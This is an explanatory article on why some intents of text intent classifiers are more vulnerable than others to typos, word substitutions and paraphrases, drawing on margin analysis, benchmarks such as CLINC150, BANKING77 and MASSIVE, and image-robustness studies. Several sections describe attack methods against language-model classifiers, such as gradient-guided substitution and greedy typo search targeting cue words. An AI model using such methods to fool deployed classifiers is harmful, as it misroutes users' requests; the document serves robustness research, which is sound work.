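# Class-specific vulnerabilities of intent classifiers under adversarial text perturbation

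## Intent classifiers, text perturbations and robustness by class

An intent classifier is a program that assigns a short text, such as a message to a bank or a request to a voice assistant, to one of several purposes, called intents. Each intent is one output class of the classifier. Other software then acts on the predicted intent, for instance by looking up a balance or cancelling a card. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) describes a wrong intent as the first point at which a conversational agent fails.

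Small changes to a text can cause an intent classifier to misclassify it. Some changes are accidental, such as typos, while others are found by someone searching for a change that causes an error. Researchers usually report the effect as one figure for the whole classifier, but that figure can look good even when the classifier gets one intent wrong most of the time. Class-specific vulnerability refers to these differences in robustness between intents, which are distinct from disparities between groups of users, such as speakers of different dialects. Most quantitative work on robustness by class concerns images. There is little direct evidence on intents, and the published figures are mostly averages over all of them.

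### From utterance to intent

An utterance is a single message or spoken request. FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues (2022), in *MASSIVE*, give the example "what is the temperature in new york", for which the correct intent is "weather query". To get there, a typical classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. A neural network, the encoder, combines these into one list of numbers for the whole utterance. From that list an output layer computes a score $z_j$ for every intent $j$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

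$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_l \exp(z_l)}$$

The classifier predicts the intent with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so an edit changes the prediction only when it gives another intent a higher score than the predicted one. The margin is the correct intent's lead over the highest-scoring other intent. Many systems also refer the decision to a person when the top probability falls below an acceptance threshold.

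The established design is an encoder with a fixed output layer that holds one set of weights per intent. Developers add this layer to an encoder pretrained on large amounts of general text, then fine-tune the whole model on labelled examples of their own intents. Casanueva and colleagues compared a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which has 340 million parameters, with a less compute-intensive design that freezes two sentence encoders and trains only a small network on top. On 77 banking intents, BERT-Large reached 93.7% accuracy with the full training set and 83.4% with ten examples per intent. The frozen encoders reached 93.4% and 85.2%.

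Such a system also needs a fallback, or out-of-scope, intent for texts that fit none of its other intents. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, trained BERT with out-of-scope texts as an additional class. On unperturbed test queries, it classified 96.9% of the in-scope ones correctly but recognised only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones.

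A prompted language model needs no training on the task. The developer writes the list of intents into the prompt, adds the utterance and asks for one label, and code then compares the generated text with the list. This design adds a way to fail, because the model may generate text that matches no intent. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models this way, ranging from 135 million to 9 billion parameters, with no labelled examples in the prompt. On a set of 60 voice-assistant intents, the best model reached 71.8% and the mean over all models was 43.2%. These models are small, so the results are weak evidence about larger systems.

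Typed decision models appeared in 2026. The caller sends a text, a question and a list of options described in words, and receives a probability for each option after a single pass through the network. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, writes the score of option $o_j$ as

$$z_j = g(s, q, o_j \mid \mathcal{O})$$

where $s$ is the text, $q$ the question and $\mathcal{O}$ the whole list. One function $g$ scores every option, so the number of options can change from call to call, and a softmax follows as before. A fixed output layer cannot do this, because its weights contain the number and the meaning of the intents. Brom studied two such models: Laya, whose weights are public, and Jev, which its vendor offers only through a programming interface. On Portuguese voice-assistant requests a fine-tuned Laya chose the right intent 97.3% of the time and Jev 95.0%. Each request came with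 only five options, however, the correct intent and four drawn at random, so these figures do not compare with those of Ganesh and colleagues, whose models had to choose among 60.

An intent's robustness probably depends on the other options in $\mathcal{O}$. The same utterance with a typo may be classified correctly when the other options are very different from the correct intent, but misclassified when one of them is similar.

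### Three benchmark datasets

CLINC150, a dataset by Larson and colleagues, has 150 intents in ten domains, from travel to small talk. The test set has exactly 30 queries for each intent, plus 1,000 out-of-scope queries. Crowd workers wrote the queries. The team put all of a worker's queries in the same split so that a classifier could not benefit at test time from having learned that worker's phrasing in training.

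BANKING77, released by Casanueva and colleagues, covers one domain in finer detail, with 13,083 customer queries under 77 intents. Some of the intents partly overlap. For example, a query about a top-up that would not go through has the intent "failed top-up", while one about a top-up that seemed complete before the money vanished has the intent "reverted top-up". The test set contains 3,080 queries, according to *Agentic Clustering* (2026), or 40 per intent on average. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) notes that critics have questioned the accuracy of some labels. Wrong labels complicate a study of individual intents because they are hard to distinguish from weaknesses of the classifier.

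MASSIVE, from FitzGerald and colleagues, consists of requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages, labeled with 60 intents across 18 domains. The English test portion has 2,974 utterances, an average of about 50 per intent, but the intents vary widely in size. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports 1,190 samples for the largest intent, or 6.9% of the total, and 6 for the smallest. That percentage implies a total of roughly 17,000, which is about the size of all the data for one language and far more than its test portion. According to *Agentic Clustering*, the intent "cooking query" has no English test utterances, so the standard English test cannot measure its robustness.

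Having so few test examples per intent limits what a figure for one intent can show. Misclassifying a single CLINC150 query lowers its intent's recall by 3.3 percentage points. Ganesh and colleagues used the first 500 MASSIVE test utterances, roughly eight per intent, which may be enough to compare models but is hardly enough to compare intents.

### Perturbations and attackers

A perturbation is a change to the text that should preserve its meaning and therefore its correct intent. The perturbation budget limits how much of the text may change, for example to one typo or 10% of the words.

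Typos are the simplest kind of perturbation. Brom generated them by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, dropping or doubling a letter, or swapping two letters. Word substitution replaces a word with a synonym or another plausible word. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, substituted only one word per sentence and achieved success rates of 82.7% on news articles and 93.5% on film reviews against a fine-tuned BERT classifier. Those classes are topics and sentiments, so the result applies to intents only by analogy. A paraphrase rewrites the whole sentence. Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, produced paraphrases by machine-translating English requests into Czech or Spanish and back, which turned "restart alarm for school" into "reboot school alarm".

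Insertion keeps the original words and adds others. Xu and colleagues noticed that adding the word "online" repeatedly caused a classifier to label business news as technology. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) combines insertion with rewriting, using a language model to disguise mathematics problems as programming tasks that human readers could still recognise as mathematics.

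Whether an altered sentence keeps its meaning is a matter of judgement, and small differences in wording can change the intent. "Cancel the alarm" and "pause the alarm" may count as paraphrases in ordinary English, but they belong to different intents in the data of Einolghozati and colleagues, so a classifier that gives them different labels is right. The team therefore had two people relabel the altered sentences, with a third to settle disagreements. Accuracy was 87.1% on the ordinary test set and averaged 29.2% on the altered sets. The second figure is much lower than paraphrasing in general would produce, because the altered sets included only sentences whose predicted intent had changed, and a sentence counted as correct only if the classifier also found every parameter in it, such as the place and the time.

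How an attacker finds a damaging edit depends on what the attacker can see. Someone with the model's weights can use gradients to estimate how much each possible substitution would lower the probability of the correct intent, then try only the most promising ones. Xu and colleagues used gradients to find in advance the words that most often change a classifier's answer, and they point out that an insider could share such a list with people who can't access the weights. An attacker who sees only the probabilities has to submit edits and keep those that lower the probability of the correct intent. An attacker who sees only the predicted label learns something from an edit only when the label changes.

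In practice, the distinctions are less sharp. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and Brom reports that about three quarters of Jev's answers assign a probability of exactly 1.00 to one option. The rounding hides small drops in confidence, so the probabilities are little more useful to an attacker than the label.

Robustness figures also mean very different things depending on how the edits were chosen. Random noise changes the text without regard to the classifier and imitates ordinary careless errors. A searched edit is the most damaging one the attacker can find within the edit budget. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) defines the attacker's aim as the worst prediction on any text the budget permits.

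Brom measured the effects of random and searched typos on the fine-tuned Laya in Portuguese. Random typos in 10% of the words lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 94.4%. A greedy search, which at each step applied the typo that most reduced the probability of the original decision, changed 27.5% of 200 decisions with a single typo (95% interval 21% to 34%), 59% with two and 77.5% with three. In English, removing one letter from "open temperature" changed the decision from "weather query" to "play music". MASSIVE's English utterances average about seven words, so typos in 10% of the words come to less than one per message, and most of the difference in damage must come from the choice of typo. These results may not extend to every model. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that the usual edits to the form of a text, including synonyms and search-based attacks, barely affect Jev.

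Accuracy on clean text is a poor predictor of robustness, even to random noise. Of the 28 models with reasonable clean accuracy in the study by Ganesh and colleagues, the most accurate, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost 11.7 points to random typos, while the related Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3. Each figure comes from a single random draw of typos. All 28 models lost no accuracy when the text was converted to lower case, but this result is probably uninformative because, as Brom notes, MASSIVE's text is already in lower case.

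### Measures for a single intent

Suppose that a test set contains $n$ utterances of one intent. The classifier gets $k$ of them right before any change, and $r$ of those stay right under every perturbation that the attack tries. Clean recall is $k/n$, the share of the intent's unperturbed utterances that the classifier gets right. The attack success rate is $(k-r)/k$, the share of initially correct utterances that the attack turns into errors. Robust recall is $r/n$, the share that is correct and stays so. Because $r/n = (k/n) \times (r/k)$, and $r/k$ is what remains after subtracting the attack success rate from one,

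$$\text{robust recall} = \text{clean recall} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

If a classifier gets 45 of 50 utterances right and the attack breaks 9 of them, clean recall is 90%, the attack success rate is 20%, and robust recall is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%, which is 36 of 50. (When $k$ is zero the attack success rate has no value, and robust recall is simply zero.)

The identity depends on the denominator of the attack success rate. *JevAdvBench* attacks only questions that the model has answered correctly, which fits the definition above. Xu and colleagues divide by all labelled sentences, so the same nine successes give 18%, and one subtracts this from the clean recall instead of multiplying. The identity holds for each intent and for the pooled test set, but not in general for unweighted averages over intents, because the mean of a product need not equal the product of the means.

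Measured robust recall is also an upper limit, because an attack that tries further edits in addition to the old ones can only find more errors. A figure therefore means little without the attack and budget that produced it.

To see what averaging does, take a service that receives 1,000 messages over ten intents, of which 20 report an emergency. Robust recall is 40% for the emergency intent and 92% for each of the others. Under attack the classifier still gets 8 of the 20 emergency messages right, and about 902 of the other 980. Overall robust accuracy is then

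$$\frac{0.40 \times 20 + 0.92 \times 980}{1000} = 91.0\%$$

and the unweighted mean, which counts every intent equally whatever its traffic, is

$$\frac{40\% + 9 \times 92\%}{10} = 86.8\%$$

Neither overall robust accuracy nor the unweighted mean across intents shows that 12 of the 20 emergency messages were misclassified. If the emergency intent had been as robust as the rest, both measures would have been 92%, so the failure lowers overall robust accuracy by about one point. Even if the attack had succeeded on every emergency message, overall robust accuracy would have been 90.2%. The unweighted mean falls further, but the effect shrinks as the number of intents grows. With 150 intents, the same failure would leave the mean at 91.7%. The failure is visible only in the emergency intent's own robust accuracy or in a summary measure that singles out the weakest intents.

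The 40% recall under attack can arise in different ways. If the classifier gets 18 of the 20 emergency messages right on clean text and the attack breaks 10 of them, clean recall is 90% and the attack success rate is 56%. If it gets only 10 right and the attack breaks 2, clean recall is 50% and the attack success rate is 20%. In the second case, most of the errors occur on clean text, so even a perfect defence against typos would recover only two of the twelve misclassified messages.

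## Why some intents lie closer to the decision boundary

The decision boundary between two intents consists of the texts to which a classifier gives both the same score. The margin shows how far an utterance is from such a tie. If $y$ is the correct intent of utterance $x$,

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x)$$

The classifier is correct when an utterance's margin is positive, and an edit causes an error when it reduces that margin by more than its original value.

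Suppose an attack can lower every margin by the same amount $d$. Clean recall is the share of an intent's utterances with a margin above zero, and robust recall is the share with a margin above $d$. The attack makes the classifier mislabel the utterances in between. Clean recall does not show how many there are, because it counts a correct answer with a tiny margin the same as one with a large margin.

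In a hypothetical classifier, the margins of two intents follow normal distributions. Intent A has a mean margin of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while intent B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Both have a clean recall of 97.7% because zero lies two standard deviations below each mean. An attack that lowers every margin by 0.5 reduces recall to 93.3% for A and 50% for B.

| Drop in every margin | Recall of A | Recall of B | Gap in points |
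|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 96.0% | 84.1% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 50.0% | 43 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 2.3% | 82 |
| 3 | 15.9% | 0.0% | 16 |

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the general rule is

$$\text{robust recall} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma} - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The first term fixes the clean recall, and it equals 2 for both intents. The second is the damage, which at $d = 0.5$ is 0.5 for A and 2 for B. An intent can even have worse clean recall and still be more robust. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, clean recall is only 90.9%, but the same attack leaves 84.1%, far more than it leaves of B.

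The gap between A and B also depends on the strength of the attack. It is small when the attack is weak and shrinks again when the attack succeeds on nearly every input, so a test that finds no gap may have used an attack that was too weak or too strong.

The example is simplified. Scores have no natural scale, so a margin of 0.5 is meaningful only relative to the drop that an edit typically causes. Real edits also lower some margins much more than others.

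### Overlapping intents

An utterance has a small margin when some other intent scores almost as high as the correct one. The most obvious reason is that the two intents mean nearly the same thing. In *Redwood*, Larson and Leach (2022) studied how this happens when developers extend a classifier or combine training data from different teams. They say two intents collide when enough queries in one overlap in meaning with queries in the other.

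A BERT classifier trained on CLINC150 got every test query of the intent "weather" right. After a 151st intent, "get weather", was added from another dataset and the classifier was retrained, its accuracy on the same "weather" queries fell to 60%. The classifier now had two labels for one kind of request and could do no better than score them about equally.

The same pattern appears on a larger scale. Larson and Leach joined 13 datasets without checking for collisions, which gave 619 intents, and then built a second version of 451 intents by merging or removing those that collided. MobileBERT, a compact encoder, reached 86.1% on the first version and 91.3% on the second. Part of that difference may come from having fewer intents to choose from. The breakdown within the unchecked version is more informative. Intents without collisions averaged 91%, those with one to five collisions averaged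 between 79% and 81%, and eight intents with 14 collisions each averaged 57%. However, 13 intents with six collisions averaged 89%, which Larson and Leach found surprising.

The first collision is associated with a loss of about ten points, and the next four with almost no further loss. This is expected because the margin depends only on the strongest competing intent.

These figures, all for clean text, show that collisions push many margins below zero. Many of the remaining correct answers plausibly have margins only just above zero. If so, an attack should lower recall on colliding intents far more than their clean recall suggests, but Larson and Leach ran no attacks to test this.

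Developers can check for overlapping intents before they train a classifier. To compare two intents, Larson and Leach match each query of one with the most similar query of the other, then average these similarities. With a good sentence encoder, this score separated colliding pairs from other pairs with an AUC of 0.963, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Developers can merge duplicates such as the two weather intents, but BANKING77's "failed top-up" and "reverted top-up" must stay separate because the bank has to respond differently to each. Only a few words distinguish such intents, so their margins will probably stay narrow however carefully someone collects the data.

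### Broad intents, rare intents and wrong labels

An intent that covers many kinds of request borders more of the other intents. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) describes deployed assistants whose intents range from very broad to very specific, with very few training examples for some of them. In an example from Larson and Leach, a general banking intent that includes balance enquiries and transfers collides with separate "balance" and "transfer" intents, which do not collide with each other. The intent most easily confused with the general one therefore varies by utterance, and a single figure for the whole general intent can hide a weak part. The fallback intent is the extreme case because it has to cover everything the other intents leave out. This may be one reason BERT recognised only 40.3% of out-of-scope queries in the CLINC150 experiments.

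During training, a classifier sees few of the ways people phrase a rare intent, so an unusual phrasing may land on the wrong side of the boundary. Training also favours common intents, because assigning doubtful cases to the more frequent class minimises the total number of errors. In ATIS, an older benchmark of flight enquiries with 26 intents, almost 74% of the samples belong to one intent, according to *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024).

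Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, give formulas for the second problem in a simple setting. Two classes follow normal distributions of the same shape, their means are $r$ standard deviations apart, and one class is $R$ times as common as the other. The best possible classifier then makes errors at these rates:

$$\text{rarer class: } \Phi\left(-\frac{r}{2} + \frac{\ln R}{r}\right) \qquad \text{commoner class: } \Phi\left(-\frac{r}{2} - \frac{\ln R}{r}\right)$$

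With $r = 4$ and equal frequencies, both classes have an error rate of 2.3%. If one class is ten times as common as the other, the error rate rises to 7.7% for the rarer class and falls to 0.5% for the more common one. The formulas already assume unlimited data, so collecting more examples in the same proportions would not lower these rates.

Wrong training labels have a similar effect to collisions. If annotators file some "failed top-up" queries under "reverted top-up", training raises the score of the wrong intent for those queries. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) note that in image tasks with uneven label noise, the noisier classes usually have lower accuracy. Errors in the test labels, by contrast, make an intent look weak without moving the boundary, and no training method can repair that.

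### Class gaps on balanced image data

Overlap, breadth, frequency and label noise are all properties of the data, but the studies that first established large gaps in robustness between classes found that training also contributes. They used images, mostly from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of equal size. Because the classes are equal in size, a shortage of examples cannot explain the differences between them.

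*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared standard training with adversarial training, in which an image classifier learns from attacked versions of its training images. After standard training, average accuracy on unattacked images was 92.9%, and the weakest class was about 9 points below that average. After adversarial training, the average was 78.9%, and the weakest class was about 30 points below it. Under attack, the adversarially trained model averaged 48.8%, and its weakest class, "cat", was more than 30 points below that average.

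Benz and colleagues found that the class-by-class pattern of accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly the same for every architecture they tested, with cosine similarities above 0.93 (1 means an identical pattern). Changing the optimiser, learning-rate schedule or weight decay affected this pattern even less. The exception was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where two networks had a similarity of only 0.64. They concluded that the differences in accuracy between classes come from the data, particularly from classes that share features with another class, as cats do with dogs.

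Tian and colleagues trained robust models on six datasets and found that robustness differed between classes on all of them. The difference between the strongest and weakest class reached 40 to 50 points on four datasets and 80 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. It was 6 points on MNIST, where overall robustness exceeded 95%. They also tested four defences against five attacks on CIFAR-10, and "automobile" was the most robust class and "cat" the least in all 20 combinations.

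Tian and colleagues' attack results also fit the margin account. Against one standard defence, replacing a one-step attack with a stronger, iterative one lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on "automobile" and 16.2 on "cat". A stronger attack lowers accuracy most where many examples lie just beyond the reach of the weaker one. They also found that the models spread their confidence more evenly over the classes for animals than for vehicles, which they take as a sign that the animal images lie closer to the boundary. This evidence is indirect, because confidence does not measure distance to the boundary.

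One experiment with images comes close to testing the cause. An attack had made a model classify 200 cat images as dogs. When the model was retrained without any dog images and attacked again, it correctly classified 119 of the 200 as cats. About 60% of the errors therefore depended on having dogs in the training data, while in the other 81 cases removing them was not enough.

The weakest class varies with the kind of perturbation. Benz and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model on images with ordinary damage such as frost and pixelation, and for most kinds of damage the weakest class was "dog" instead of "cat". Similarly, the intent most vulnerable to typos may be robust to paraphrases.

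### How robust training widens a gap

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) investigates why adversarial training affects classes so unequally. (This is a different Xu from the one who studied single-word changes.) In its CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training raised the clean error rate from 1.8% to 6.1% for "automobile", but from 11.3% to about a third for "cat". It also reduced the error rate under attack less for "cat", from 100% to about 82%, compared with a fall from 100% to 34.3% for "automobile".

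The paper describes the disparity as absent from models with standard training. This is too strong, since the clean error rates it reports for such models range from 1.8% to 11.3%. Under attack the claim is true, but only because the attack succeeded on every image of every class, so the result cannot show which class was more fragile.

To explain the effect, they analysed a problem small enough to solve exactly. It rests on these premises:

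- There are two classes, and they are equally common.
- Each class is a round cloud of points that follows a normal distribution. In $d$ dimensions, one cloud has its centre at $\theta = (\eta, \ldots, \eta)$ and the other at $-\theta$.
- One cloud is more spread out than the other. Its standard deviation is $K$ times as large, with $K > 1$.
- The classifier is linear, so the boundary is a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions.
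- The attacker may shift every coordinate of a point by up to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon < \eta$.
- Data are unlimited, so each kind of training finds the classifier that is best by its own criterion.

Standard training minimizes average error on clean points. The boundary that achieves this lies closer to the centre of the compact class than to that of the scattered class, because few of the compact class's points lie that far from its centre. The scattered class still has the higher error rate.

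Robust training minimises the average error under attack. The strongest attack pushes every point straight towards the other class, which has the same effect as moving the two class centres closer together. The best boundary for the shifted points lies further towards the scattered class. Xu, Liu and colleagues prove that, compared with standard training, this lowers the clean error rate of the compact class and raises that of the scattered class.

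Numbers make the trade visible. Let $K = 2$, and measure distances in standard deviations of the compact class, along the line through the two centres. Place the centres at 2 and −2, and let the attacker move each point by 0.5. The formulas in the paper, and the same calculation for attacked points, give these error rates:

| | Compact class | Scattered class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, clean | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
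| Robust training, clean | 2.8% | 14.9% | 8.8% |
| Standard training, attacked | 12.3% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| Robust training, attacked | 7.8% | 21.5% | 14.6% |

Robust training lowers the average error under attack by half a point. Error falls by 4.5 points for the compact class but rises by 3.6 points for the scattered class. The small average improvement therefore obscures that the weaker class is worse off both on clean data and under attack.

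With standard training, the compact class in the table loses 7.5 points under attack and the scattered class loses 5.8. This complicates the idea that spread makes a class fragile. As with intent B, the compact class loses more because its margins are clustered within the range the attack can overcome. The scattered class is weaker overall because it starts from a higher clean error rate.

The assumption of a linear boundary limits how far this result generalizes, because the best boundary between clouds of unequal spread is curved. However, Xu, Liu and colleagues obtained a similar result when they trained a small neural network on simulated data. The difference in error rate between the two classes comes entirely from their unequal spread, and it disappears under either kind of training if $K = 1$.

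Hu and colleagues criticise the choice of such specific parameters. They allow any means and any covariance shared by both classes, and they make one class more common than the other. Robust training generally lowers clean accuracy for both classes without creating a gap when the classes are equally common, but it widens the gap when they are not. In the earlier example, with $r = 4$ and a ratio of ten to one, an attacker who can move each point by half a standard deviation effectively reduces the distance between the classes from 4 to 3. The best robust classifier then relies more heavily on the difference in frequency, and the clean error rate of the rarer class rises from 7.7% to 10.9%.

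The result changes for heavy-tailed distributions, where points far from the centre are fairly common. Hu and colleagues prove that, for one such distribution, standard and robust training both end up assigning every point to the more common class if the imbalance is large enough, so robust training adds nothing to the gap. If the classes are far enough apart, robust training can even narrow it. In their experiments on MNIST, the gap added by robust training grew with the imbalance, but on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes it fell almost to zero at ratios of five and ten to one, where standard training already misclassified almost all of the rarer class.

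The two analyses suggest that robust training enlarges an asymmetry already present in the data, in spread or in frequency, but does not necessarily do so when the tails are heavy. It is unclear which distribution encoded utterances resemble. Hu and colleagues measured the gap only in clean accuracy, so their results do not bear directly on robust recall.

Neither analysis accounts for overfitting, because both assume unlimited data. *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, an undated student paper by Ahn, indicates that overfitting matters. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, adversarial training raised the standard deviation of clean accuracy across classes from 12.7 to 21.6 points. Accuracy on the class "fox" never exceeded 5% under attack, however strong the perturbations in training. Under attack, one model correctly classified more than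 80% of the training images of foxes but none of the test images, so it had memorised the class without learning to recognise it robustly. Adversarial training helped least with classes whose accuracy was unstable during ordinary training.

### Gaps in more robust models

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) covers more models than any of these studies. It evaluates 22 publicly available robust image classifiers, 17 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet, without attacking them. The score for a class is based on how far the model's confidence in the correct class exceeds its confidence in the most likely other class, so it is similar to an average margin.

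"Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and "dog" was the weakest in the other four. The strongest class was "automobile" in ten models, "horse" in five and "truck" in two. Shah and colleagues infer that some classes are weak because of the data, not the training. Their sample alone cannot establish this, because all 17 models had some form of robust training. The standard models of Xu, Liu and colleagues support the inference, since "cat" and "dog" already had the highest clean error rates in them.

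Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models tend to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes. On CIFAR-10, the gap in scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.43. Their detailed results do not suggest that the weakest class became less robust as models improved. The model with the highest accuracy under attack had a gap of 0.33, and its weakest class scored 0.28. The model with the lowest accuracy had a gap of only 0.13, but its weakest class scored 0.04 and its average class 0.09. By this score, the weakest class of the best model was about three times as robust as the average class of the worst one. When all scores are near zero, the gap between them must be small. Relative to the average score, inequality between classes mostly fell as models became more robust.

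The absolute gap also depends on a model's overall confidence. The model with the smallest gap classified 73.7% of attacked images correctly, but its average score was 0.11. Another model classified 66.4% correctly and had an average score of 0.22. The first model's gap is probably small more because of its low confidence than because it treats the classes equally. A robustness gap is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing the robustness of the weakest class.

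### From pixels to words

The definition of the margin applies unchanged to text. An intent whose margins cluster at small values will have more utterances misclassified than one with large margins, provided that edits lower the margins of both by similar amounts. The strongest rival intent should also matter for text, and Redwood provides direct evidence of this from clean text. It is plausible that the same intents are weakest in every model, but this needs testing on intents.

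The analogy is weaker for text because edits do not move all utterances by similar amounts. An image attack can shift every pixel slightly in any direction, so an image close to the boundary is almost always vulnerable. Text edits are discrete, and the attack budget limits their number but not how far each one moves the encoded utterance. An utterance near the boundary may be safe because no permitted edit moves it across, while a single edit may be enough to get a distant one misclassified. The distance an attacker can move an utterance therefore differs between utterances and probably between intents, whereas both Gaussian analyses assume that it is the same for every point.

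Perturbed texts do not necessarily end up in a neighbouring intent. Tian and colleagues found that attacked images of animals were mostly misclassified as other animals, and that dogs were almost never classified as trucks. But Brom's one-letter edit caused a weather query to be classified as a request for music, although the two intents have little in common. The presence of a similar intent explains why some margins are small, but a damaged word can produce a text that does not clearly belong to any intent.

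An intent classifier also has to respond to the single word that separates "cancel the alarm" from "pause the alarm", so some of the narrowness that makes overlapping intents fragile is needed to tell them apart. Image classifiers rarely face this problem. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a wide margin around it is always desirable.

Standard image classifiers failed completely under the attacks that Xu, Liu and colleagues used, and gaps in robustness between classes became visible only after adversarial training. An intent classifier without such training, however, can keep most of its decisions when an attack makes only small changes to the text, as Laya did when Brom's search could use only one typo. Gaps between intents could therefore be measurable in ordinary fine-tuned models, where they would reflect the data and standard training without the added effect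 of adversarial training.

Typed decision models would make it easy to study how competing intents contribute to an intent's vulnerability. Tian and colleagues had to retrain an image classifier to see how removing the dog class affected the cat class. A typed decision model receives its options at each call, so an experimenter can delete the strongest competitor from the list and repeat the attack without retraining. If most of an intent's failures disappear, overlap with that competitor was the main cause. If the inputs are instead assigned to another wrong intent, the attack probably destroyed the words that identified the correct one.

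## How edits remove the words an intent depends on

An edit can shrink an utterance's margin by lowering the score of the correct intent or by raising the score of another one. The first happens when the edit damages a cue word, a word that raises the correct intent's score. In "cancel the alarm", the cue is "cancel", because "alarm" fits several other intents equally well. A person can easily read "cancle" as "cancel", but a classifier often cannot.

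### What a typo does to a word

The tokenizer keeps a word as one token if the word is in its vocabulary and otherwise splits it into smaller tokens. The network receives a list of numbers for each token rather than its letters, and training has adjusted those numbers to the contexts where the token occurred. Two spellings that differ by one letter can therefore reach the network as completely different tokens.

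In a film review example from *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020), a typo turned "inspire" into "inspird", which BERT's tokenizer split into "ins", "pi" and "rd". This left BERT with three fragments it had seen mainly in other words. Some typos do less harm because they leave most of the split intact. The tokenizer divides "robustness" into "robust" and "ness", and an extra "s" at the end only adds a third piece. In the paper's tests, inserting extra characters did the least damage and hitting the wrong key did the most.

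The damage also depends heavily on which word the typo hits. Sun and colleagues trained BERT to label film-review sentences as positive or negative, then used gradients to rank the words in each sentence by their influence on the result. They placed typos in the most informative words, the least informative words or random words, and measured the accuracy that remained:

| Number of typos | Most informative words | Random words | Least informative words |
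|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

One typo in the most informative word did more damage than ten in the least informative ones. The column for informative words stops falling at 53% because the search kept returning to words it had already misspelled.

People were no better at noticing the harmful typos. Ten readers had three seconds per sentence to spot a misspelling. With five typos per sentence, they noticed something wrong in 41 of 100 sentences when the typos were in uninformative words, and in 19 when they were in informative ones. Uninformative words are often very common, such as "it", and misspellings of common words are easy to notice.

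To test whether subword splitting caused BERT's drop in accuracy, Sun and colleagues gave the same misspelled sentences to two older networks that read whole words, one of which also used character sequences. A single typo lowered their accuracy by about six points, compared with more than 20 for BERT. This result is consistent with the subword explanation, but the typos were selected to damage BERT, so the test was easier for the older networks. The study concerns only sentiment, so it applies to intents only by analogy.

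### Intents with one cue and intents with several

The number of cue words matters as well as their spelling. Suppose that each intact cue word $i$ adds a fixed weight $w_i$ to the margin, and that the margin would be −0.5 without any cues:

$$m = -0.5 + \sum_i w_i$$

Intent A has one cue word, with a weight of 3.5. Intent B has three, with weights of 1.25, 1.25 and 1.0. Both intents start with a margin of 3, which means a probability of 95% if there is only one other intent. A typo that destroys a cue word removes its weight, and an attacker destroys the heaviest cue first.

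| Cue words destroyed | Margin of A | Margin of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 | – | 0.5 |
| 3 | – | −0.5 |

The classifier gets intent A wrong after one word is destroyed, but intent B only after three. You can't predict this difference from the margin or confidence on the clean text, because both are the same for the two intents. The difference comes from how much damage each edit does. In the earlier example with normal distributions, every edit did equal damage, and the intents differed in how their margins were spread.

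In general, an attacker who can destroy $k$ words succeeds when the total weight of the $k$ heaviest cues exceeds the original margin. So having several cues does not protect an intent if one of them carries most of the weight. An intent with cues worth 3.2, 0.2 and 0.1 also starts with a margin of 3, and it also fails once the attacker destroys the word worth 3.2.

Random errors also make the classifier fail more often on A than on B. If each word has a 10% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, the classifier gets A wrong 10% of the time and B only 0.1% of the time, since all three of B's cues must be destroyed. If an attacker chooses where to put a single typo, the error rate is 100% for A and zero for B.

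Short commands tend to resemble A because they contain few words that could indicate the intent. Ganesh and colleagues give average lengths of 6.8 words for MASSIVE, 8.3 for CLINC150 and 11.9 for BANKING77. A single typo affects half of the words in "open temperature" but only about a twelfth of those in a typical banking query.

A longer query resists edits better only if its extra words favour the correct intent over its strongest rival. In a query about a failed top-up, the word "top-up" raises the scores of "failed top-up" and "reverted top-up" alike, so it cancels out of the margin between them. A long query can still depend on one word if most of its words work this way. Overlapping intents may therefore be fragile both because their margins are small to begin with and because few words support those margins.

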